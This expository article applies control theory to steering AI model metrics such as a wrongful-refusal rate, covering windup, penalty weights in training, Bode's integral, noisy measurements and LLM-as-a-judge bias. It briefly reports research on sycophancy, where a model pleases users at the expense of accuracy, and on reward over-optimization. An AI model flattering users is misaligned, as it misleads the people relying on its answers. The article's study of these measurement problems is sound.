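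With b = 1, the old total drops out of the equation, and the next setting is the lever's actual position plus half the latest error. Engineers call this the incremental form. Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues chose it for a reference implementation of PID partly because it has built-in protection against windup. A company is therefore protected from windup if it calculates each new threshold from the one now in use, but not if it recomputes the threshold from the whole history of errors.

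An instant reset can do harm when the controller also has a proportional term. Suppose the limit is 3 and the proportional term alone is 4. The reset then sets the integral term to −1, so the two add up to 3. As the error shrinks, the output drops below the limit while the metric is still far from its target, and the metric covers the remaining distance slowly. In simulations by Caparroz and colleagues, after a change of target, an instant reset produced up to 65 percent more total error than a slower reset.

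For temporary disturbances they found the opposite. A common rule of thumb, which they cite from Åström and Hägglund's book, made the reset too slow, and in one example a faster reset cut the total error by 38 percent. Fast resets also worked better when delays were long. No method was best in every case, and they simulated only simple industrial processes, so the rankings may not apply to language models.

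These remedies require the controller to know where the lever really is. For a half-followed prompt, nobody does. Leaky integration avoids the problem by forgetting a fraction ρ of the total each period:

I_{k+1} = (1 − ρ)·I_k + L·e_k.

With ρ = 0.1, the total can't pass 10 in this example, and the lever leaves its limit six days after the disturbance ends. But a leaking total holds its level only if a continuing error replaces what leaks away. With D steady at 6, the rate settles at 4.33 percent instead of 4, so the loop loses the main benefit of integral action. Some controllers that steer a model token by token use a leaking total despite this drawback.

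### Penalty weights in training

Windup can also occur while a company trains a model. Suppose the company wants a high reward, but also wants some cost, such as the length of answers, to stay within a limit. A common method multiplies the cost by a penalty weight λ, subtracts it from the reward, and adjusts the weight as training goes on:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + K·(C_k − d)).

C is the measured cost, d is its limit and K is a step size. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. It accumulates the error, so the update is integral control.

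*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) drew this connection for simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. In one task, the cost and the weight oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as they would under a badly tuned integral controller. Adding a proportional term damped the swings, and a derivative term reduced overshoot. A larger K also removed the swings, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. PID is harder to tune when several constraints act on one model. In a test in *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly steady near their limits.

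The correction in the robots' training could also saturate. To keep the training steps a similar size, Stooke and colleagues divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives the cost a share of λ/(1 + λ). That share is 0.9 when λ is 9 and 0.99 when λ is 99. Raising λ from 9 to 99 therefore barely changes the training, but λ must then fall all the way back to 9 before the share returns to 0.9.

The floor at zero prevents windup in the other direction. Without it, a model that stayed well within the limit for a long time would build up a negative total, and later violations would go unpenalized until the total rose back to zero. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as integrator windup and uses a form of back-calculation against it. It proves that the method converges for convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in, but training a language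 model is not convex.

Some methods add up only the violations and ignore the periods when the cost is below its limit. This keeps out noise from constraints that the model already satisfies. But as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, the weight then cannot fall once the violations stop. In the refusal example, the total would stay at 22.5.

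### Evidence from language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a case of windup, though not under that name. An earlier method for training language models passed each stored weight through the tanh function, a smooth curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights in use then stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints, because the curve falls slowly from its upper limit. A stored value of 3 gives a weight of 0.995, and when the stored value falls to 1, the weight is still 0.76. The remedy was to clip the weights at −1 and 1 instead, similar to stopping the total at 3 in the refusal loop.

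Work on shortening reasoning models' answers shows why a penalty weight needs a ceiling. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a budget for the average number of tokens per answer. Each answer earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus the penalty weight λ times the fraction by which it exceeded the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that score is below the 0 given to a wrong answer within the budget, so training would favor brevity over correctness. With a ceiling on λ, one model's answers became 52 percent shorter on four mathematics tests, while its accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 percent.

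Their penalty was also one-sided, applying only to tokens over the budget. When they tried a penalty that kept rewarding shorter answers below the budget, the answers became extremely short and useless early in training. A one-sided penalty makes windup less harmful, because a penalty weight that is still too high doesn't penalize answers within the budget.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule that kept λ between 0 and 1, and compared it with a constant weight. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the moving weight shortened answers by 63 percent and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while the constant weight shortened them by 58 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For a larger model with a tight length target, the two did almost equally well. The comparison tests whether the weight should move, so it doesn't show how much the ceiling helps.

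In both methods the error is the average length divided by the target, minus 1. It has no upper bound but cannot fall below −1, so the weight can rise much faster than it falls. Answers that average four times the target length add 3 units of error per step, while answers 10 percent under the target remove only 0.1. Without a ceiling, it would take 30 steps of the second kind to undo one of the first.

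Other designs limit the stored error directly. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for training a model that reads images and text, uses a PID controller to hold the model at a set distance from a reference version. The controller clips its running sum of errors, explicitly to prevent windup. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own constraint and weight. The model persistently fails to meet some of these constraints, so saturation may never end. A relaxed version of the method stops those examples' weights from growing indefinitely, much as a leak would.

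*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids the accumulation by using a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected harm exceeds its limit. Like proportional control, a fixed penalty has no memory to wind up, but it guarantees only that any remaining violation stays within a bound, not that it is zero.

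## What can no controller do?

With a suitable gain and a lever that stays within its range, the refusal loop settles after every lasting jump in D. But D also drifts as the customer base changes, swings between weekdays and weekends, and moves a little from day to day for no identifiable reason. A linear controller that reduces some of these movements has to magnify others. This is a theorem, so better tuning can't prevent it. Weaker limits apply to all controllers, including neural networks and teams of people.

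### Slow and fast disturbances

Engineers sort disturbances by frequency, or how fast they change. Any record of D is a sum of waves with different cycle lengths, and a wave with an N-day cycle has frequency 1/N. A slow drift is mostly waves with long cycles. The fastest wave that daily measurements can show goes up one day and down the next, so frequencies run from 0 to 1/2.

The sensitivity function S gives the factor by which the loop shrinks or magnifies each wave. Without delay, the two equations for the refusal rate combine into

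e_{k+1} = (1 − L)·e_k + (D_{k+1} − D_k).

Let z stand for a shift forward by one period, so that e_{k+1} becomes z·e and D_{k+1} becomes z·D. Solving for the ratio of e to D gives

S = (z − 1)/(z − 1 + L).

For a wave with a cycle of N days, z is the point at an angle of 360°/N on the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane. The magnitude of S at that point, |S|, is the size of the wave in the refusal rate divided by the size it would have if the lever stayed fixed. The loop reduces the wave if |S| is below 1 and magnifies it if |S| is above 1.

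With L = 1, the lever cancels all of yesterday's disturbance, so today's error is the change in D since yesterday. If D rises by 0.1 points a day, the error stays at 0.1 however high D climbs. But if D alternates between 11 and 13, the lever is always set for the previous day's value, and the refusal rate alternates between 2 and 6 percent. A lever fixed at 8 would have kept the rate between 3 and 5 percent, so the loop has doubled the swing. For a disturbance with a cycle of N days, |S| = 2·sin(180°/N), which equals 1 when N is 6, so the loop reduces slower cycles and magnifies faster ones.

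| Cycle of the disturbance | L = 0.5, no delay | L = 1, no delay | L = 0.3, two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 12 days | 0.84 | 0.52 | 2.15 |
| 7 days | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| 6 days | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 4 days | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.86 |
| 2 days | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

The lower gain magnifies the fastest waves less, but it starts magnifying at longer cycles, just under nine days. It therefore makes a weekly rhythm in users' requests 10 percent larger. The loop in the last column just met both of the usual stability margins, but it still more than doubles a disturbance with a 12-day cycle.

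### Bode's integral

In every column, reductions at some frequencies come with magnification at others. Hendrik Bode published the law behind this in 1945, in a book on amplifier design. For loops that work in separate periods, it takes the form

(1/2π) ∫ ln|S(e^{iω})| dω = 0,

where the angle ω runs from −π to π. In words, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero. The logarithm makes halving one wave and doubling another cancel exactly.

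The result holds under four conditions. The system and the controller must be linear and must not change over time. The closed loop must settle. Nothing in the loop may grow when left alone. And a correction must take at least one period to reach the metric. Without this last condition, the trade-off disappears. If a correction could change the same measurement that it responds to, proportional control with gain K would give |S| = 1/(1 + K) at every frequency, so a large K would make |S| small at all of them.

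*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives a short proof. S is a fraction whose top and bottom are products of terms z − a. In the refusal loop, a is 1 on the top and 1 − L on the bottom. The proof relies only on the average of ln|z − a| around the unit circle, which is 0 if a lies on or inside the circle and ln|a| if a lies outside.

One way to see this is to place n evenly spaced points on the circle, at the solutions of zⁿ = 1. The product of their distances from a is |aⁿ − 1|, so the average logarithm of the distance is ln|aⁿ − 1|/n. As n grows, aⁿ goes to 0 if a is inside the circle, and so does the average. If a is outside, aⁿ dominates and the average goes to ln|a|. When L is between 0 and 2, both values of a in the refusal loop are on or inside the circle, so the logarithms of the numerator and denominator each average zero. The one-period delay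 makes the constant in front of the fraction 1.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture to control engineers, Gunter Stein of Honeywell proposed treating the integral as a conservation law. He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

### The price of a wide reduction

Suppose the company wants to reduce disturbances tenfold over the slowest 20 percent of frequencies, which are those with cycles of ten days or longer. If M is the average magnification over the other 80 percent, then

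0.2·ln(1/10) + 0.8·ln M = 0,

so M = 10^{1/4}, or about 1.78. M is a geometric average, and the loop must magnify some waves by at least that much. A tenfold reduction over the slowest half of frequencies, with cycles of four days or longer, forces an average magnification of ten over the rest.

This trade-off can still be worthwhile, because the integral weights every frequency equally, while real disturbances are larger at some frequencies than at others. Suppose D contains a 60-day wave that rises and falls by 5 points and a day-to-day alternation of 0.2 points. With L = 1, the loop cuts the slow wave to about 0.5 points and doubles the fast one to 0.4. If the sizes were reversed, the company would do better to leave the lever alone.

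In the published version of the lecture, Stein (2003) argues that real equipment behaves as its model predicts only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth, so the designer has to fit both the reduction and the magnification below it. Without this limit, a designer working in continuous time could spread the magnification over endless high frequencies, so thinly that nobody would notice it. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a continuous-time example in which the reductions outweigh the magnifications, because the loop's response falls off only slowly at high frequencies. This cannot happen in a loop with a full period of delay.

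The highest frequency in a daily loop is one cycle every two days, and the usable range may be narrower still. Suppose the company can predict the effect of its corrections only for cycles of four days or longer, and the loop leaves faster cycles unchanged. All the amplification that offsets the tenfold reduction then falls on cycles between four and ten days, which make up 30 percent of the frequency range. The average magnification there is at least 10^{2/3}, or about 4.6.

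### Deviations that grow by themselves

If a deviation left alone grows by a factor p per period, as when users copy a trick from one another, the numerator of S has a term with a = p, which lies outside the unit circle. This raises the average of ln|S| from 0 to ln p. If several parts of the system grow independently, the logarithms of their growth factors add. Emami-Naeini and de Roover computed the integral numerically for a magnetic levitation system with a growth factor of 1.22 and got an average of 0.2, as the formula predicts.

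If p = 1.2, a deviation doubles in just under four days, and the average of ln|S| is 0.18. Even a company that asks only for stability has to accept an average magnification of 1.2. It can spread this evenly by removing about 37 percent of each measured deviation, which makes outside disturbances 20 percent larger at every frequency. If it also wants the tenfold reduction over the slowest 20 percent of frequencies, the average magnification over the rest rises from 1.78 to 2.23. If it wants that reduction over the slowest half, the average magnification over the other half rises from 10 to 14.4.

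Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, an error in its pitch doubled in about 0.12 seconds, while its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. From these numbers and the performance the aircraft needed, Stein calculated that even the best possible controller would magnify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75, too much to meet the military's standard margins. Several design teams using software that optimized the controller automatically discovered this only late in the project, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Stein concluded, as a rule of thumb, that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate at which errors grow.

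If the rule carries over to a behavior with p = 1.2, the company needs predictable control over cycles as short as three and a half days, which it doesn't have if it takes a week to judge a sample of conversations. Applying Stein's rule here is an analogy, because the rule comes from aircraft, but the integral behind it is a theorem for any linear loop.

Limits on the lever are also more dangerous when deviations grow. In the last section's example, saturation kept the refusal rate two points above its target until the disturbance ended, and then the loop recovered. With p = 1.2 and a lever that can remove at most 3 points a day, a 15-point deviation would grow by 3 points in a day, which the lever can just cancel. A larger deviation keeps growing even with the lever at its limit. Stein states as a general fact that a controller with bounded power can stabilize an unstable system only against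 small enough disturbances.

The two accidents in the lecture involve this kind of failure. A prototype of the Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as its controller required. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor was unstable at low power, where more steam strengthened the reaction and so produced more steam. When the power began to climb, the automatic controls inserted the available rods at full speed, which was too slow. The operators had already disabled several automatic shutdown circuits, and the ban on running at low power was only a written rule. Stein argued that engineers should make these limits plain to everyone who designs or operates such a system. The limits also give a company a reason to weaken the self-reinforcement itself, for instance by slowing the spread of a trick, because a smaller p loosens them for every possible controller.

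### How much measurement a growing deviation requires

Suppose a team knows only that a growing deviation lies somewhere in a range one point wide. With p = 1.2, the range is 1.2 points wide a day later. The team's own corrections shift the range but don't narrow it. Only measurement does that, and one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best halve the range. With r bits a day, the width changes by a factor of 1.2/2^r, which is below 1 only if

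r > log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26.

One well-chosen yes-or-no question every three days could be enough, because the range grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time, but the range more than doubles in four days, so one question every four days would be too few. According to the data-rate theorem, a controller of a linear system with growing deviations needs more than log₂ p bits per period, summed over all the parts that grow, where p is each part's growth factor per period.

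The classical theorem assumes perfect measurement, with information lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measurement itself must supply information at no less than this rate, even if it is noisy or nonlinear. Under some regularity conditions, any higher rate is enough if the remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve. Otherwise the guarantee requires additional information.

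The requirement is easy to meet for something like a refusal rate. A daily reading that can take 16 values carries up to four bits, which in principle is enough for any p below 16. Delay is the tighter constraint in practice. With a delay of 14 days, the proportional correction discussed earlier fails once growth passes about 7 percent a day, even though controlling that growth requires only about 0.1 bits of measurement a day. The 7 percent limit is specific to proportional correction, while the data-rate theorem applies to every controller.

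Reducing disturbances takes more information than preventing runaway growth. Martins and Dahleh (2011) derive an inequality that covers both in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*. If the measurements reach the controller over a channel that carries C bits per period, the total reduction can't exceed C − log₂ p. The total is the base-2 logarithm of the reduction at each frequency, averaged over all frequencies, with zero counted wherever the loop doesn't help. A tenfold reduction over the slowest 20 percent of frequencies gives a total of 0.66 bits a day, so with p = 1.2 the company needs a channel that carries at least 0.93 bits a day.

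For nonlinear systems, the theorem takes several forms, depending on the goal. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews a result that the same formula, applied to the growth of small deviations near a target, gives the minimum rate for holding the system there. Keeping the system within a wider region and bringing it back from anywhere each call for different methods.

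### Controllers that are not linear

A language model is nonlinear, and so is the control applied by a team that ignores small errors and rewrites the prompt after a large one. The response of such a loop to two waves together is generally not the sum of its responses to each, so S no longer describes it and Bode's integral doesn't apply. This leaves open whether a well-designed nonlinear controller could escape the trade altogether.

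For purely random disturbances, a short proof shows that it could not. Let the uncorrected rate be D_k = D̄ + w_k, where D̄ is constant and w_k is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ² that is independent of everything that happened before. The error is

e_k = w_k + c_k, with c_k = D̄ − 4 − u_k.

The company sets the lever before the shock arrives, using any rule it likes, so c_k can depend only on the past. It is therefore independent of w_k, and the average of their product is zero. The mean squared error is then

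E[e_k²] = σ² + E[c_k²],

which is never below σ². The company reaches this minimum only by holding the lever still at D̄ − 4. Any reaction to the shocks adds error. The integral rule with L = 1 doubles the variance, and with L = 0.5 the variance rises by a third. The proof covers real shifts in behavior, but reacting to sampling noise in the measurement adds variance too.

Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, extend the argument to disturbances that are partly predictable. Their bound on the mean squared error is

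E[e_k²] ≥ 2^{2h}/(2πe),

where the e on the right is the number 2.718… and h is a conditional entropy. It measures, in bits, how uncertain today's disturbance remains to someone who knows all the earlier ones. The proof again relies on the fact that today's correction depends only on the past. Given the past, the correction merely shifts the disturbance by a known amount, which leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The error is therefore at least as uncertain as the unpredictable part of the disturbance, and an uncertain quantity must have a certain minimum spread.

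If the unpredictable part follows a bell curve, the bound is its variance. Suppose nine tenths of each day's deviation in D carries over to the next day and a fresh shock is added. Without control, D then has a standard deviation 2.3 times that of the shocks. The best possible controller would cut this standard deviation by 56 percent, because it could remove the part that carries over but not the shocks. The simple rule with L = 1 comes within 3 percent of this limit, so the company would gain almost nothing from a more sophisticated controller.

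The assumptions are very general. The loop needs at least one period of delay, and the disturbance must be independent of the loop's starting state. The system and the controller can be any functions that use only the past and the present, so the bound covers every learning algorithm. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, and Fang and Zhu point out that the bound holds for whichever one they approximate.

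This generality makes the bound less precise than Bode's integral, an equation that fixes the balance between frequencies exactly. The general bound gives only a minimum for the overall error, and sometimes no controller can reach that minimum. For example, if a disturbance's shocks follow a bell curve, the corresponding lower bound on the largest possible error is finite, but no controller can keep the error within a finite limit, because the next shock can be of any size.

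Stronger limits require more assumptions about the system. For a linear system whose deviations grow without control, *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) gives a minimum size of the error under any stabilizing controller. The error here is the sum of the correction and the disturbance as it enters the system, and its minimum size is multiplied by the system's growth factors. With a growth factor of p = 1.2, the minimum standard deviation is 20 percent higher than it would be without the growth.

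Versions of Bode's equation that keep the comparison between frequencies require signals whose statistics don't change over time. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2018) allows nonlinear controllers for such signals when the disturbances follow a bell curve. The controlled system must still be linear, and the equation becomes a lower bound. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) generalizes the formula to nonlinear systems by replacing the sensitivity function with entropies, and recovers Bode's result in the linear case. A deployed model whose users, prompts and weights keep changing may not have stable statistics for long, so the general bound is safer to apply.

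Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, express the common idea as another conservation law, under which feedback that uses only the past can't reduce the total randomness that outside sources put into the loop. But a controller can do better if it learns about a disturbance in advance. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, study a controller that receives a preview of the disturbance over a channel of limited capacity, and find that the limit then differs from Bode's only by a constant. In the refusal example, if the sales team knows that a hospital chain will start using the model on Monday and tells the team that runs the filter, that team can move the lever before the refusal rate rises, which tuning could not achieve.

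### The "waterbed" and its limits

Engineers call the trade-off in Bode's integral the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve of ln|S| down at some frequencies makes it rise at others. The trade-off is between slow and fast changes in the same metric, so it doesn't support another claim people use the image for, that fixing one behavior of an AI model must make another one worse. For example, Bode's integral does not imply that reducing wrongful refusals must increase flattery.

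Bode's sensitivity integral doesn't limit lasting improvements. Integral action makes the sensitivity S zero at frequency zero, which removes constant errors completely, and a single frequency has no weight in the average over all frequencies. With enough independent controls, a company could hold every metric on target indefinitely, but its system would respond worse to fast disturbances.

The version of the theorem for several metrics, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover also prove, comes closest to the popular claim. It replaces |S| with the magnitude of the determinant of a matrix that describes how every disturbance affects every metric. For two separate loops, the determinant is the product of their sensitivity functions, and gains and losses balance within each loop. If the loops interact, one metric may gain at the expense of another, but the theorem doesn't require it. Behaviors can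 trade off for other reasons, as when one threshold governs both wrongful refusals and missed harmful requests.

Experiments have found that fixes cause side damage, but they don't seem to simply shift a fixed total from one area to another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured how techniques for reducing one bias affect a combined score for fluency and freedom from stereotypes. Techniques targeting racial bias lowered the average score on questions about professions by 3.2 points, but they also lowered the score on race by 1.7. Techniques targeting professional stereotypes lowered the score on professions by 3.16. If the techniques were only shifting a fixed total, scores in the targeted areas should have risen.

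*Beacon* (2025) reports a "whack-a-mole" effect in sycophancy, the tendency of models to please users at the expense of accuracy. The language model Llama 3.1 8B mostly erred when a question was framed emotionally, so the researchers added an instruction to ignore the user's feelings. Accuracy fell from 88 to 79 percent, and a new type of error appeared, related to tone. Emotional framing still caused more than two thirds of the errors, and because total errors had risen, the number it caused roughly doubled. This is evidence that the instruction was a poor way to steer the model, and a better one might improve both behaviors.

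A third use of the image also refers to a theorem, this time about a trade-off between possible systems. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (2026) considers controllers designed from recorded data, without exact knowledge of the system. It derives a lower bound on their risk, averaged over the systems that might have produced the data. A method that beats the bound for some of these systems must do worse for others. But the company has only one of these systems, so it can still beat the bound with a method that favors that one.

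## What if the metric is noisy or wrong?

The controller in the earlier examples worked from the true refusal rate. A real company has to estimate that rate by having people or another model judge a sample of conversations. Chance makes the estimate too high on some days and too low on others. Mistakes in the judging can also push it in the same direction every day. Careful tuning limits the damage from chance errors, but it can't reduce a constant error, because nothing in the estimate distinguishes that error from the true refusal rate.

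### Chance errors and the loop gain

If the true rate is 4 percent and the company checks 1,000 randomly chosen harmless requests each day, the standard error of its reading is √(0.04 × 0.96/1000), or about 0.62 percentage points. On roughly one day in three, the reading will fall below 3.4 or above 4.6 percent even if the true rate stays the same.

Let n_k be the chance error in day k's reading, with variance σ². The integral rule now responds to e_k + n_k instead of e_k, so without delay the true error follows

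e_{k+1} = (1 − L)·e_k − L·n_k.

Each new chance error is independent of the true error that day, so their variances add. Once the loop has settled, the variance V of the true error stays the same from day to day, which means V = (1 − L)²·V + L²·σ². Solving for V gives

V = σ²·L/(2 − L).

This is real variation in how the model treats users, and the controller causes all of it. The daily readings include this variation plus fresh sampling error, so their variance is V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − L).

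| Loop gain | Share of noise variance that reaches true behavior | Standard deviation of the true rate (points) | Standard deviation on the chart (points) | Days to halve a lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.64 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.88 | gone after 1 |

Delay makes the loop noisier as well as less stable. With a gain of 0.3 and a two-day delay, 35 percent of the noise variance reaches the true rate, about twice as much as without delay.

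The lowest gain is not always the best, because D moves too. If D takes a random step each day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the true error is smallest with a gain of about 0.27, where its standard deviation is 0.38 points. With a gain of 1 the loop reacts too much to noise, and with a gain of 0.05 it lags behind D. Both raise the standard deviation of the error to about 0.65 points. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings, gives the same gain of 0.27.

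### The funnel experiment

The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated what happens when people correct for chance. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel and tries to get them to stop as close as possible to a target on a sheet of paper. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still. Most people respond to a miss by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction, which is the integral rule with a gain of 1. Each marble then misses by its own scatter minus the previous marble's scatter, which doubles the variance.

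Two other habits are worse. Some people measure the correction from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, so each miss repeats the last one in the opposite direction, with new scatter added. Others aim the funnel at the spot where the last marble landed. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, notes that the first habit makes the system "explode" and the second takes it further and further from the target. A company that adopted each month's measured refusal rate as the next month's target would be doing the second.

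Deming called such adjustments tampering. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* says that when a process is stable and centered on its target, any adjustment only increases the variation. This agrees with the proof in the last section that reacting to pure shocks always adds error. But a company can't assume that its refusal rate is stable and centered, so it needs a way to tell when to adjust it.

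### Control charts, dead bands and averaging

Factories use control charts for this. The company would draw a line at 4 percent, set limits three standard errors above and below it, at about 5.9 and 2.1 percent, and adjust the lever only when a reading falls outside those limits. Chance alone would put a reading outside them about once a year. If the true rate rises to 6 percent, the chart signals within two days on average, but a rise to 5 percent takes about nine days to detect.

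A program can apply the same caution by using a dead band, which means it ignores any error smaller than a fixed size. The lever then stays still most of the time, but integral action no longer guarantees zero error, because the true rate can stay anywhere inside the band for a long time.

Averaging reduces the noise itself. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping many marbles with the funnel fixed, finding their average position, and then making a single adjustment. For the refusal rate, the mean of seven daily readings has a standard error of 0.23 points instead of 0.62. However, the readings in that mean are three days old on average, so averaging adds delay. If the company corrects every day using the mean of the last N readings, the loop settles only if

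L < 2N·sin²(π/(2N)).

The limit is the familiar 2 for N = 1 but falls to 0.69 for N = 7. The company can avoid this problem by moving the lever once a week and averaging only the readings taken since the last move, but a new error then lasts a week or more.

A larger daily sample would reduce the noise without adding delay, but human judges are slow and expensive. Many companies therefore use a language model instead, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. The model can judge every conversation, so the sampling error becomes tiny, but the model's own mistakes remain.

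### A grader that is wrong in the same direction

Integral action drives the gap between the metric and its target to zero. If the metric always reads b points above the true refusal rate, the loop settles when the metric reaches the 4 percent target, leaving the true rate at 4 − b percent. A grader that reads one point too low would hold the true rate at 5 percent. Changing the gain would only change how quickly the loop gets there.

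The bias depends on the true rate. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of wrongful refusals (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of all other replies (a specificity of 95 percent). If 40 of 1,000 replies are wrongful refusals, the grader flags 32 of them and 48 of the other 960. The measured rate is therefore 8 percent, while the true rate is 4 percent. Only two in five flags are correct, because wrongful refusals are rare and the 5 percent error rate applies to all the other replies.

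For a true rate θ, the reading is

p = 0.05 + 0.75·θ.

The reading can't fall below 5 percent, even if the model never wrongly refuses anything. If the company sets the target for the reading at 4 percent, the controller will loosen the filter until the lever reaches its limit, which also causes windup. The filter will then stop nothing, not even harmful requests, while the chart shows a reading only one point above the target, which looks like a near success. To aim for a true rate of 4 percent, the company should have set the target for the reading at 8 percent. The slope of 0.75 also lowers the loop gain by a quarter, since the reading moves by only three quarters of any change in the true rate.

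### Correcting the reading with human labels

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p − 0.05)/0.75.

The correction turns a reading of 8 percent into 4 percent. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders. The company estimates the grader's error rates by having people label a calibration sample that the grader has also judged.

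The calibration sample has its own sampling error. Suppose people label 500 wrongful refusals and 500 other replies, and the grader flags 400 of the wrongful refusals and 25 of the other replies. The formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a standard error of about 1.25 points for the corrected rate, even if the grader has processed so many conversations that p is exact. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the rate of false flags, so labels are more useful on the other replies. Their rule for dividing up the labels would assign about 850 of the 1,000 to those replies, reducing the standard error to about one point. People would also need to find fewer wrongful refusals, and finding 500 would take about 12,500 randomly chosen conversations.

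For behavior this rare, the correction is less precise than having people judge 1,000 random conversations directly, which gives the 0.62 points from before. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected grader beats human judgment with the same number of labels. None of the seven graders they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, though one did on an easier benchmark. In a control loop, the correction has the advantage that the company can reuse the same calibration every day, whereas direct judging needs new labels each time. But any error in the calibration is reused too, so the controller holds the true rate at the wrong value for as long as the company uses that calibration.

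Reusing a calibration is safe only if the grader's error rates don't change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that they differed greatly between two models answering the same biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.75 in the refusal example, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The grader's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with a single calibration for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A company that releases a new model and keeps the old calibration runs the same risk.

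Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on the current model's own answers:

estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ·(grader's rate on all traffic − grader's rate in the labeled sample).

The second term adjusts for a labeled sample that happens to contain too many or too few refusals. A poor grader gets a λ near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the refusal example, the best λ is about 0.39, and 1,000 random human labels then give a standard error of 0.52 points instead of 0.62. This is a modest improvement, but the method doesn't assume that the grader treats a new model like the old one. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was too large.

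Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ and related methods become biased if the share of wrongful refusals has changed since people labeled the sample, while the 1978 correction does not. A company that has to reuse old labels is therefore better off with the 1978 correction, provided it has checked that the grader's error rates haven't changed. If it has fresh labels, it can use PPI++.

### How accurate graders are, and how they drift

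The grader in the worked example is not unusually bad. *DART* (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat on 200 cases, asking it to judge whether a retrained model's answer had drifted toward harm. Measured against the labels of two human annotators, DeepSeek-Chat caught 80.4 percent of the harmful cases, and 84.5 percent of its flags were correct. It agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. But about half of the sample was harmful, and the figures imply that DeepSeek-Chat flagged 15 of the 98 harmless cases. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic with 4 percent harmful answers, it would flag 18 percent of all answers, and fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The false-flag rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, which is probably easier to judge than a sample chosen for testing.

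A grader can also change when its provider updates the model behind it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had three versions of a grader score about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score on eight of nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07. Keeping the model but giving it a stricter prompt lowered the average on eight of the nine, by 0.04 to 0.23. Even smaller shifts would matter to the refusal loop. If the grader's rate of false flags rose from 5 to 6 percent while the company held the reading at 8 percent, the true rate would drop from 4 to 2.7 percent. The controller would loosen the filter in response to the extra false flags, even though the true rate had not risen.

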